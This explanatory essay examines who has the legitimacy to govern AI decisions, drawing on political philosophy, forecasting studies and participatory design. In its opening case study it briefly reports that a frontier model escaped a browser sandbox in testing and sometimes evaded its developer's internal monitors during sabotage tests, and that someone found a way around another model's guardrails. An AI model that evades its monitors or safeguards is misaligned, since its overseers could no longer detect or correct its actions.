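# Public participation and expert authority in deciding how AI is governed

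## Who decides about AI, and what makes a decision legitimate

AI governance is the body of laws, institutions and company rules that shape how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate about it is over what the rules should be, such as which uses to forbid and which tests to require before a launch, but people also disagree about who should decide. One tradition, strong in AI ethics, holds that the people whose lives AI changes must have real power over it. Another, strong in AI safety, relies on expert regulators, scientific panels and the internal rules of the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Both draw on an older debate in political philosophy about who may decide for others, and on what grounds.

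### A release decision and the people who might claim it

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model, Astra, had reached the level of cyberattack capability it labels "Critical". With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In one test it escaped a web browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a page from touching the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the same announcement OpenAI judged its own safeguards good enough for release. It released Astra two days later, initially limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when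 testers asked it to perform certain acts of sabotage.

Who had the right to make that call? Quite a few parties could claim it:

- OpenAI, which built the model, owns it and knows it best. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.
- The US administration. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted the release of an earlier model at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).
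- Congress, and the voters who elect it. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wants the government to have the power to halt development of models too powerful to contain easily, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported.
- Outside evaluators and auditors, who may have the technical skill without the same stake in sales.
- Other countries' governments, since an attack can cross borders.
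- Security teams that would use the model to find and repair flaws, and that lose a tool if OpenAI withholds it.
- People who will never open the model but depend on a hospital, bank or power grid that an attacker might break into.

Even the legal basis for the administration's claim was unclear. An order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review and gave the government no authority to approve or block launches, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Yet in July two unnamed sources told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could have the newest models, while a White House official denied that it approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

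### What testing can settle

The release decision involves factual questions about how likely and how bad harm would be, and value questions about how much risk is acceptable and for whose benefit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, then decides whether the risk left after safeguards is tolerable, a step it calls a "systemic risk acceptance determination". The severe harms include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, figures that closely follow California's 2025 law on frontier AI. A legislature therefore helped define what counts as a catastrophe, but the company decides how much risk of one to accept.

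A hypothetical example shows why better measurement would not settle the disagreement. Suppose every expert agreed that releasing a model adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack, for an expected loss of $10 million a year, and that defenders using the model would prevent $30 million of losses. Judged by total losses alone, release is the better choice. But the savings might go mostly to firms with large security teams, and the losses to clinics that have none. Someone who thinks it wrong to impose a danger on people who get nothing in return can accept every figure and still oppose release.

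### Legitimacy in two senses

The word "legitimacy" has two senses, which need separate evidence. A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make decisions for others, and in the sociological sense if people accept that it has that right. A poll showing that most Americans were content with the Astra release would be directly relevant to OpenAI's sociological legitimacy. It would not establish the company's right to decide, because people can accept a power for bad reasons or without knowing what its holder does.

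Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a demanding normative standard of legitimacy, under which those who govern must justify their decisions with reasons that the people they bind could reasonably accept. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the sociological sense, which concerns whether people actually accept an authority, and argues that good performance alone does not produce acceptance. His main evidence is social media platforms, which made it far easier to speak and organise, yet the public still came to ask why a few firms should set the rules for speech. Meta responded with its Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews moderation decisions. In Abiri's view, such a board can justify how a company uses its power but not why the company should hold it. The analogy applies well to AI companies that write their own safety rules. Its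 limit is that a company can lose much of its public acceptance and keep its power, since billions of people went on using the platforms throughout the dispute.

### Who took part, how well it turned out, and what happened in between

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who studied the European Union, traced legitimacy to two sources in *Governing in Europe* (1999). Input legitimacy comes from who took part in a decision, and output legitimacy from how good its results are. An elected parliament relies heavily on input. An independent central bank relies more on output, since few voters choose its governors and its supporters point to stable prices. Technocracy, rule by people who hold power because of their technical expertise rather than because anyone elected them or the decision affects them, depends almost entirely on output for its legitimacy. OpenAI's public case for releasing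 Astra also relies on output, because it rests on safeguards that work and on benefits to defenders. But someone has to decide what counts as a good result, which raises the question of value again.

In a 2013 article, Vivien Schmidt, another scholar of the European Union, added "throughput", the quality of the process between input and output. It covers whether decision-makers act competently, openly and accountably, and whether they listen to those with an interest in the matter. She argued that input and output can partly make up for each other, so people may forgive an unelected body that produces good results. A good process does not make up for the lack of both, but a corrupt, biased or incompetent one damages even a decision with wide participation and good results.

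In June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two models, Fable 5 and Mythos. It acted after Amazon told officials about a way around Fable's guardrails that could expose the model's cyberattack abilities. Amazon had taken the matter to the Treasury Secretary, who already knew of Mythos because large banks planned to use it. The government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic took both models offline. The decision had some input legitimacy because an elected president headed the administration, and it may have prevented real harm. But as Axios pointed out, the country had no clear answer on who should make such a call, what evidence should trigger it, or how the public would know it was justified. On Schmidt's account, a good outcome would not make up for these gaps in the process.

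### The all-affected principle

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This principle has clear appeal for AI. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) argues that AI now reaches so far into healthcare, insurance and the media that every citizen has a stake in it, but that companies and policymakers keep the decisions to themselves.

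The standard difficulty with consulting the people a decision affects is that who is affected depends on what is decided. If OpenAI releases Astra with full cyber capabilities, for example, a hospital in Kenya may face new attacks. If OpenAI withholds it, the hospital's position hardly changes, but security teams lose a tool. If only American firms get access, foreign competitors suffer. The consultation is supposed to determine the outcome, but choosing whom to consult requires already knowing it. Somebody has also already decided which options to consider, and that decision itself benefits some people and harms others.

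The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in a 2007 article that avoiding the circle would require including everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda might affect, which comes close to giving everyone in the world a vote on everything. Goodin took this conclusion seriously, but many others have looked for something narrower. One alternative gives a say only to those whom a rule binds, which explains why citizens vote on their own country's laws. It fits a product release badly, since OpenAI exposes the Kenyan hospital to danger without binding it to anything. Another alternative gives people more say the more they stand to lose, but leaves open who measures the stakes. A more modest response replaces the vote with contestation, the power of those subject to a decision to challenge it and have it changed or stopped. This lets people come forward once they can see the harm, though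 for a cyberattack that may be too late.

### Why knowing better does not put anyone in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund answered an objection that defenders of expert rule might raise here, that getting the answer right matters more. He divided the case for rule by the wise into three claims: that some political decisions are better than others, that some people know better than the rest which these are, and that this knowledge gives them authority over the rest. He accepted the first two but rejected the third, calling the inference from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor, for example, may know which operation a patient needs but has no right to perform it if the patient refuses.

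Estlund argued that political authority must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people can dispute any list of the wise. They can also suspect that a group chosen for its learning shares some bias that the learning does not correct. That worry applies to frontier AI, where much of the expertise needed to judge a model is within the companies that sell them. Estlund still thought knowledge mattered. He defended democracy partly because he thought it makes better decisions than chance would, in a way that no reasonable person has grounds to reject.

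In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan conceded that expertise does not give anyone authority over others, but argued that incompetence can disqualify people from having it. If people have a right not to suffer ignorant decisions, badly informed voters may have no right to impose theirs. This is a serious argument against unrestricted popular control, and it depends partly on how well experts and crowds actually judge. But it does not establish who should decide instead, so even if voters were shown to understand little about software exploits, that would not give OpenAI the right to make the Astra decision.

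Experts can get authority in other ways, chiefly by delegation, in which an elected body transfers a limited power that it can in principle take back. In France and Britain, ministers ordered the Covid-19 lockdowns on scientific advice, and voters could remove those ministers. Ter-Minassian, in arguing for expert leadership, offers the lockdowns as an instance of epidemiological expertise overriding public opinion, but in these two countries the advisers influenced the decision without having the authority to make it.

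### Ends for citizens, means for experts

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) that citizens choose the ends of society and that politicians, officials and experts work out the means, much as passengers can choose a ship's destination without knowing how to navigate. This division of labour preserves political equality only if the experts pursue the ends that citizens chose and citizens can tell whether they do. Christiano later suggested that people with partial knowledge of a field, such as politicians, journalists and interest groups, can do much of this checking for everyone else.

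In *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay dated 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Setting such limits is a choice of ends, so on Christiano's view the decision belongs to citizens, whatever the proposal's merits.

In the Astra release, it is harder to separate the public's choice of goals from engineers' technical decisions. Suppose citizens have decided that defenders should benefit and the risk of severe harm should stay low. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber assistance, against 59% for its predecessor. Engineers can measure this rate, but they can't work out from the word "low" whether 91.5% is enough, given the other safeguards. OpenAI also expects the safeguards to slow or block legitimate work at times, including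 defence, so whoever decides how strict to make them also decides how much inconvenience defenders bear for everyone else's protection. The choice to give a small group of testers the strongest version first also determines whose systems get repaired first, though it looks like a technical precaution.

Measuring a model's dangers also involves value judgements. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. That is a judgement about whether a needless restriction is worse than a missed danger. A defender of Christiano could answer that citizens need only state their ends in more detail, and that experts can send the hard trade-offs back to them. That may be right, but most people learn what they would give up for safety only when someone shows them specific trade-offs, and by then the experts have already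 chosen which options to assess.

### Accountability as a test

Whoever decides, one can ask whether they have to answer for it. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in a 2007 article as a relation between an actor and a forum, and his definition works as a test with three parts:

1. **Information.** The actor must explain its conduct to the forum.
2. **Debate.** The forum can question the actor and judge the conduct.
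3. **Consequences.** The actor may suffer for a bad verdict.

Rost judges existing arrangements by whether they provide information, a structured forum for discussion, and consequences. Publishing a report provides only the first. The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI does well on all three, because makers submit evidence, advisory committees discuss it in public, and the agency can recall a product. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, does poorly. Trade secrecy blocks information, no structured forum exists in which its maker must defend an error, and consequences come only occasionally, when a jurisdiction restricts such a tool. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's ratings, but he states his criteria openly enough for others to dispute them.

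OpenAI supplied a good deal of information about Astra, some of it unflattering, but debate and consequences are weaker. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks who audits company risk reports in general and who decides whether they are good enough. A voluntary accord between the White House and six companies, including OpenAI, would provide part of an answer. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, it calls for an external auditor by the end of 2026 and for an independent board committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. That would create a forum of sorts, but as long as the accord stays voluntary, the consequences depend largely on the companies' own boards and on political pressure. The Anthropic shutdown, by contrast, had drastic consequences but hardly any debate.

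### AI ethics and AI safety

The AI ethics community formed around harms that automated systems already cause, such as biased facial recognition, unfair scoring of welfare claimants and intrusive surveillance at work. Its members include computer scientists, lawyers, sociologists and activists, many of whom meet at the annual Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, first held in 2018. *Gender Shades* (2018), a typical early paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. The developers had evidently either not noticed the disparity or not cared about it, and the people affected had no say. The community tends to conclude from such cases that the people affected by a system need power over it, including the power to refuse it.

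AI safety formed around a different fear, that very capable systems might escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the idea, and the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, supplied much of the early money and many of the recruits. Many AI safety researchers work inside AI companies. Because the worst harms have not happened yet, no injured group can testify to them, and the community relies on technical tests and forecasts. It usually favors giving decisions to a competent specialist body. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios that the country needs a technically capable agency that can engage deeply with companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that consists mostly of work for specialists: risk assessments, audits, evaluators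 embedded in companies and limits on the speed of development.

The two communities overlap, and neither is uniform. On the safety side, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support, which gives the public something like a veto. On the ethics side, *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Deborah Raji and colleagues, proposes a system of accredited third-party auditors, which would rely on experts to address the harms that AI ethics studies. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that the split between near-term and long-term concerns was a mistake, since many of the same institutions would have to deal with both.

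## Whether experts judge better than the public

The AI safety community's preference for specialist bodies depends partly on the factual premise that people who know more about AI make better decisions about it. Estlund's expert/boss objection, that knowing best does not give anyone authority, would apply even if the premise were true. But anyone who defends an expert agency by its results, an appeal to output legitimacy, needs the premise to be true. It is true for some questions about AI, but nobody has yet been able to test it on others, including the ones that worry AI safety researchers most.

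### Votes weighted by knowledge

Epistocracy is a system that distributes political power according to knowledge. Its best-known defender is Jason Brennan, whose article *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) compares badly informed voters to a jury that ignores or misunderstands the evidence. Such a jury wrongs the defendant if it convicts. Brennan argued that an electorate also makes high-stakes decisions and imposes them by force, including on people who voted the other way. He concluded that electorates, like juries, must be competent, and that universal suffrage does nothing to ensure this.

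In the same article, Brennan conceded that restricting the vote is also unjust, because reasonable people could reject the restriction. He claimed only that it is less unjust than universal suffrage and would probably have better results.

Brennan's proposals would also put far more people in charge than the word "expert" suggests. In *Schleisser contra Brennan on Epistocracy, Sort Of*, Brennan (2016) doubted that "rule of experts" was a fair name for his view. His schemes included giving the vote to the best-informed 30% of voters or, his favourite, letting everyone vote and weighting the votes by demonstrated knowledge. In the United States, even the first scheme would empower tens of millions of people, few of whom could evaluate an AI model. His argument therefore supports a specialist AI agency less than it first appears to.

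In *Against Epistocracy*, Moraro (2018) objected that Brennan mistakes competence for trustworthiness. The difference matters for AI because an engineer may know what a model can do and still have a financial reason to play down the danger. María Pía Méndez argued that well-informed voters tend to be alike and so lack reliable information about how other citizens want a policy carried out. Gibbons (2022) disputed this argument in *On Epistocracy’s Epistemic Problem*. Good polling might supply some of that information if someone thought to ask for it.

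### The case for large groups

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore responded to the case for rule by the knowledgeable. She argued that a large, inclusive group can make better decisions than a small group of experts, even if each expert judges better than the average member of the large group. Her argument rests partly on the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

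Condorcet considered a choice between two options, one of them correct, that a group makes by majority vote. He assumed that each voter has the same probability *p* of being right and that the voters' judgements are statistically independent, so that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is:

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

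Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. Each term gives the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which they form a majority. As the group grows, P(n) rises towards 1 if *p* is above one half and falls towards 0 if *p* is below one half.

If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. A majority of nine experts who are each right 70% of the time does better, at about 90%. But with 201 of the weaker voters, the majority is right about 92% of the time, so the larger group is more accurate than the experts even though each member is less accurate than any expert. A majority can also be less accurate than its members. If each of the 101 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time.

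The theorem does not show whether people's chance of being right is above or below one half. On a question most of them have never considered, such as whether a model's sandbox is secure, there is little reason to expect them to do better than chance, and a common misconception could make them do worse.

Independence is just as important. If all 101 voters copy one newspaper that is right 55% of the time, the majority is also right 55% of the time. If only 21 voters copy the newspaper and the other 80 judge for themselves, still at 55%, each voter is as accurate as before, but the majority is right only about 58% of the time, down from 84% when all 101 judge independently. When the newspaper is wrong, at least 51 of the other 80 voters have to be right to outvote its readers, which happens only about 7% of the time.

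A shared influence does not always have this effect. Estlund argued in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that the presence of opinion leaders does not easily settle whether voters are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, found a deeper tension between the assumptions of independence and competence. Voters who share evidence can count as independent if one takes that evidence as given and considers only how each voter interprets it. But when the evidence is misleading, most voters who interpret it sensibly will be wrong, so the competence assumption fails and adding voters cannot correct the error.

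Ter-Minassian describes two distortions in popular accounts of AI, exaggerated threats and unrealistic optimism. If the two mislead similar numbers of people, the errors may partly cancel in a vote, but if one dominates, they will not. Experts can also share errors. If nine specialists all rely on one company's test results, their combined judgment is closer to one independent opinion than to nine.

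### Does diversity trump ability?

Landemore also relied on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004 about groups that solve problems together. In their model, each person can improve some solutions but gets stuck at others, and when one gets stuck, another takes over. Hong and Page showed that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group outperforms a group of the best individual problem solvers, a result they summarised as "diversity trumps ability".

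Suppose, for example, that a safeguard has four possible designs, worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 points. Ann can get from either of the two worst designs to the one worth 2, but can't improve that one. Bob can only get from the design worth 2 to the one worth 3. Starting from a random design, Ann averages 2.25 points and Bob 1.75. Two people who think like Ann still average 2.25, because they get stuck at the same design, while Ann and Bob together always reach 3.

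The theorem generalises this by assuming that, for every design except the best, someone in the population can improve it. A large enough random group will almost certainly include all the people needed to reach the best design. The best individuals drawn from a large enough pool are copies of the same top performer.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, called Hong and Page's work a misuse of mathematics. She argued that their theorem, once stated correctly, is trivial because its assumptions nearly contain its conclusion. She also thought the results showed the benefits of randomness more than those of diversity. Daniel Kuehn defended Hong and Page in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017). He dismissed most of Thompson's criticisms as wrong or irrelevant but thought her point about randomness was valuable for theories of democracy. Romaniega (2023)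 extended the criticism to Landemore, arguing that she misstates the theorems she uses and that her conclusion does not follow from them.

For AI governance, the theorem's assumptions are a bigger problem than the charge that it is trivial, since a theorem can follow easily from its assumptions and still be useful. In the model, everyone can recognise a better solution when shown one, and everyone agrees on what "better" means. Most people could not tell whether a new safeguard for Astra was an improvement, and those who could might disagree about how much inconvenience to defenders it was worth. The theorem is still a good reason to put people with different blind spots on the same team, such as hospital security staff and a company's own engineers, but it is much weaker support for putting a technical question to a mass vote.

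### How well experts have forecast AI

Forecasts allow a more direct test of expertise, because they can eventually be checked against events. The largest early test concerning AI was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American organisation that studies prediction. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and could earn money by persuading others.

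The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reported that the median expert estimated a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster estimated 1%. The two groups differed most over AI. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.38%.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of argument. They suggested that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by events. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics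 put it at 0.12%.

None of these numbers represents expert opinion in general. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out. But the public's estimates are even less reliable. In a separate survey, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when the question asked for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of rare events.

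The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be scored by 2025, all of them short-term. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This is strong evidence that individual experts beat individual laypeople at short-term forecasting, but it does not test Landemore's claim about large groups. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts did improve accuracy considerably, as she would expect. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend.

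AI progress surprised both experts and superforecasters. On average, experts had given a 24.6% probability to the results that AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. Knowledge of the field helped, but experts still thought these results unlikely. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so it did not show whom to believe about extinction.

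In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began a regular survey of computer scientists, industry staff, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. Most of the forecasts also fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads, so a government that wants to follow expert opinion has to choose which experts to follow.

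The Forecasting Research Institute presented some of the panel's early results as probabilities when they were predictions of what other panelists would later say. It corrected this after readers complained, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel underestimated short-term progress again in late 2025. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reported this result and concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. But the test was small. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved three between them.

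The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that seem likely to be wrong in a similar way. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public. On 8 May the evaluation organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Expertise made little difference on this question, and both groups seem to have guessed too low.

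### What experts and the public disagree about

Surveys that ask experts and the public the same questions can show where they disagree, but not who is right. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, carried out in 2024. One covered 5,410 American adults and was weighted to represent the population. The other covered 1,013 US-based experts, whom Pew found among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. The expert results are unweighted, so they represent only the people who answered.

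| Share who | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| expect fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| are highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| are highly concerned about biased AI decisions | 55% | 55% |

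In FRI's 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, a smaller gap between experts and the public than Pew found. FRI's panelists had signed up to make forecasts and may differ from Pew's sample, so the result does not show that the public has warmed to AI since 2024. Experts were not more hopeful than the public on every question. About two-thirds of both groups expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with about half of the superforecasters.

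Some of these disagreements are about facts. In twenty years it should be possible to count truck drivers and see whether the experts or the public were closer. In the rest of the table, though, "positive" combines a prediction with a judgement about what matters, so knowing more would not necessarily make the public more positive. Two people could both expect AI to raise national income by a tenth and put a million clerks out of work, and disagree about whether that is good for the country.

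Pew's results also suggest that experts' views depend on more than knowledge. Among the experts, 63% of men but 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. These experts may know different parts of the field, but they also have different interests and experiences. A panel made up mostly of male engineers in industry would probably be more optimistic than one drawn from the whole field.

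### Where experts have a track record

Experts clearly judge better than the public on technical questions that someone can check quickly. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about how far to trust experts, concluded in a 2009 article that skilled intuition develops where the environment is regular and people get prompt feedback. Much of computer security meets these conditions. An engineer who claims that a model can escape its sandbox can demonstrate the escape to people who could never have found the flaw themselves.

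Experts are also better than the public at forecasting what AI will be able to do over the next few years, but a government should use their forecasts with care. Their errors on AI benchmarks have mostly been underestimates of progress, so averaging more forecasts will not remove them. A regulator that waited to prepare for a capability until the date the median expert predicted would often have been late.

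There is hardly any record of how well experts predict AI's effects on society over decades. Knowing how to train a model does not make someone good at predicting how employers will use it, and labour economists or the workers themselves may know more about that.

Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, and short-term accuracy has not helped to identify whose estimate to trust. An agency that used the estimate of the tournament's AI experts would plan for a risk about eight times as high as one that used the superforecasters' estimate. This disagreement does not justify using the public's estimate instead, because that depends heavily on how the question is worded. Even a reliable estimate would not determine how much weight to give the interests of future generations.

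## Participatory design and the duty to affected communities

Polls and forecasting tournaments measure what people know about AI in general, but people who live or work under a particular system often know something more specific. A warehouse worker knows which aisles take longer than the scheduling software allows, and a welfare claimant with two irregular jobs knows that none of the options on the online form fit her situation. Many people in AI ethics think such people should help shape the systems they are subject to.

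Advocates of participatory design have two reasons for it, which Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, call instrumental and normative. The instrumental reason is that participation leads to better systems, because users and subjects know things that builders don't. The normative reason is that including the people a technology affects is right in itself. If a company could learn everything a warehouse worker knows from sensors, only the normative reason would remain. That reason also supports a right to refuse, because someone with a claim over a system can reject it without first proving that it works badly.

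### From the factory floor to Design Justice

Participatory design means designing a system together with the people who will use it or be subject to it. It began in Scandinavia as a way to involve workers in planning their own jobs. In the early 1970s the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard helped the Iron and Metal Workers' Union study the computer systems that employers were bringing into factories. Norwegian unions then negotiated agreements that gave workers information about new systems and a say in how employers introduced them. An employer who ignored the workers' ideas faced a dispute with their union. Later versions of the method often lacked comparable backing for participants. Delgado and colleagues note that "co-design", a close relative now common in the technology industry, usually leaves out the politics.

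The disability movement made a broader claim with its slogan "nothing about us without us", which spread internationally in the 1990s as a protest against doctors, charities and officials who ran disabled people's lives for them. The UN's 2006 convention on disability rights legally requires governments that join to consult disabled people closely and actively involve them in decisions that concern them. This duty falls short of the slogan, since a government can consult people and then overrule them.

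Sasha Costanza-Chock, an American design scholar, applied these traditions to AI in *Design Justice* (2020). The book opens at an airport body scanner. Before each scan, a security officer presses a button for male or female, and the machine flags any body that differs from its template for that sex. Costanza-Chock, who is trans and nonbinary, gets flagged whichever button the officer presses. Designers could cause this unintentionally, just by assuming that everyone fits one of two templates, which someone with Costanza-Chock's experience would have questioned at once. The book argues that communities should lead the design of what affects them, with professional designers as facilitators, and that designers should first find out what already works in a community.

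### Which kinds of participation transfer power

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its programmes for poor city districts, thought officials used the word "participation" for almost anything. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she sorted the practices they called participation into eight rungs.

| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's verdict |
|---|---|---|
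| 8. Citizen control | Residents run the programme | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents have a majority of seats or a veto | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Residents and officials negotiate and share decisions | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | A few residents get seats, but officials can outvote them | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for views and promise nothing | Tokenism |
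| 3. Informing | Officials announce their plans | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat residents' attitudes as the problem | Non-participation |
| 1. Manipulation | Residents sit on a committee that only approves | Non-participation |

Only the top three rungs of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation transfer power. Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification, since neither residents nor officials form a single bloc. It also ranks arrangements by who holds power, which is a matter of input legitimacy, and not by whether the resulting decisions are good.

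The same project can be on different rungs for different decisions, so it helps to look at one closely.

### WeBuildAI, step by step

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, finds volunteers to drive surplus food from shops and canteens to shelters, food pantries and similar organisations. Its dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation by hand. On busy days one dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations, and because dispatchers often chose what was convenient, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce the workload and distribute food more fairly. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so getting food to poorer ones means longer drives for volunteers.

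In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping the people involved settle this trade-off. They began with 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Each built a model of their own priorities.

The researchers first chose eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's neighbourhood and the number of weeks since its last donation. A web page then showed each participant pairs of imaginary recipients and asked which should get the food. After 40 to 50 of these choices, a program estimated the weight *w* that the person gave to each factor *x*, so that their model could score any recipient:

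score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈

The program set the weights so that recipients a person had chosen tended to score higher than those they had rejected. Participants could also write a scoring rule themselves. When the 15 who completed the study picked the model they thought represented them better, ten picked the learned model and five picked their own rule. One of the five, who ran a shelter and food pantry, picked his rule even though it matched 76% of his answers on a fresh set of pairs and the learned model matched 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers.

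When a new donation comes in, each model ranks all possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings using the Borda count. With *m* recipients, the first in each ranking gets *m* − 1 points, the second gets *m* − 2, and so on down to zero for the last.

To simplify, suppose there are three pantries and one model for each group. Pantry A is in a well-off area near the donor, C is in the poorest area and far away, and B is in between on both counts. On scales from 0 to 1, their travel times are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and their poverty rates are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the staff model gives poverty a weight of 2 and travel time a weight of −1, it scores A at 0.2, B at 0.6 and C at 1.0. A volunteer model with weights of 1 and −2 scores them at −0.2, −0.3 and −0.7, so it ranks A first. Suppose the full set of rankings is as follows.

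| Model | Share of votes | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | C | B | A |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | C | B | A |
| Volunteers | 19% | A | B | C |
| Donors | 11% | B | A | C |

If each group has one vote, A gets 3 points, B gets 5 and C gets 4, so the food goes to B. With the vote shares in the table, A gets 49 points, B gets 111 and C gets 140, so the food goes to C.

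The rankings are invented, but the vote shares are averages of what the participants proposed. According to *WeBuildAI*, all but one participant thought that a group's influence should depend on its role. Thirteen of 15 gave the most weight to the charity's staff, who knew the whole operation. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the least weight or tied them for least. This resembles Brennan's proposal to weight votes by knowledge, except that here the people who lost influence had agreed to it.

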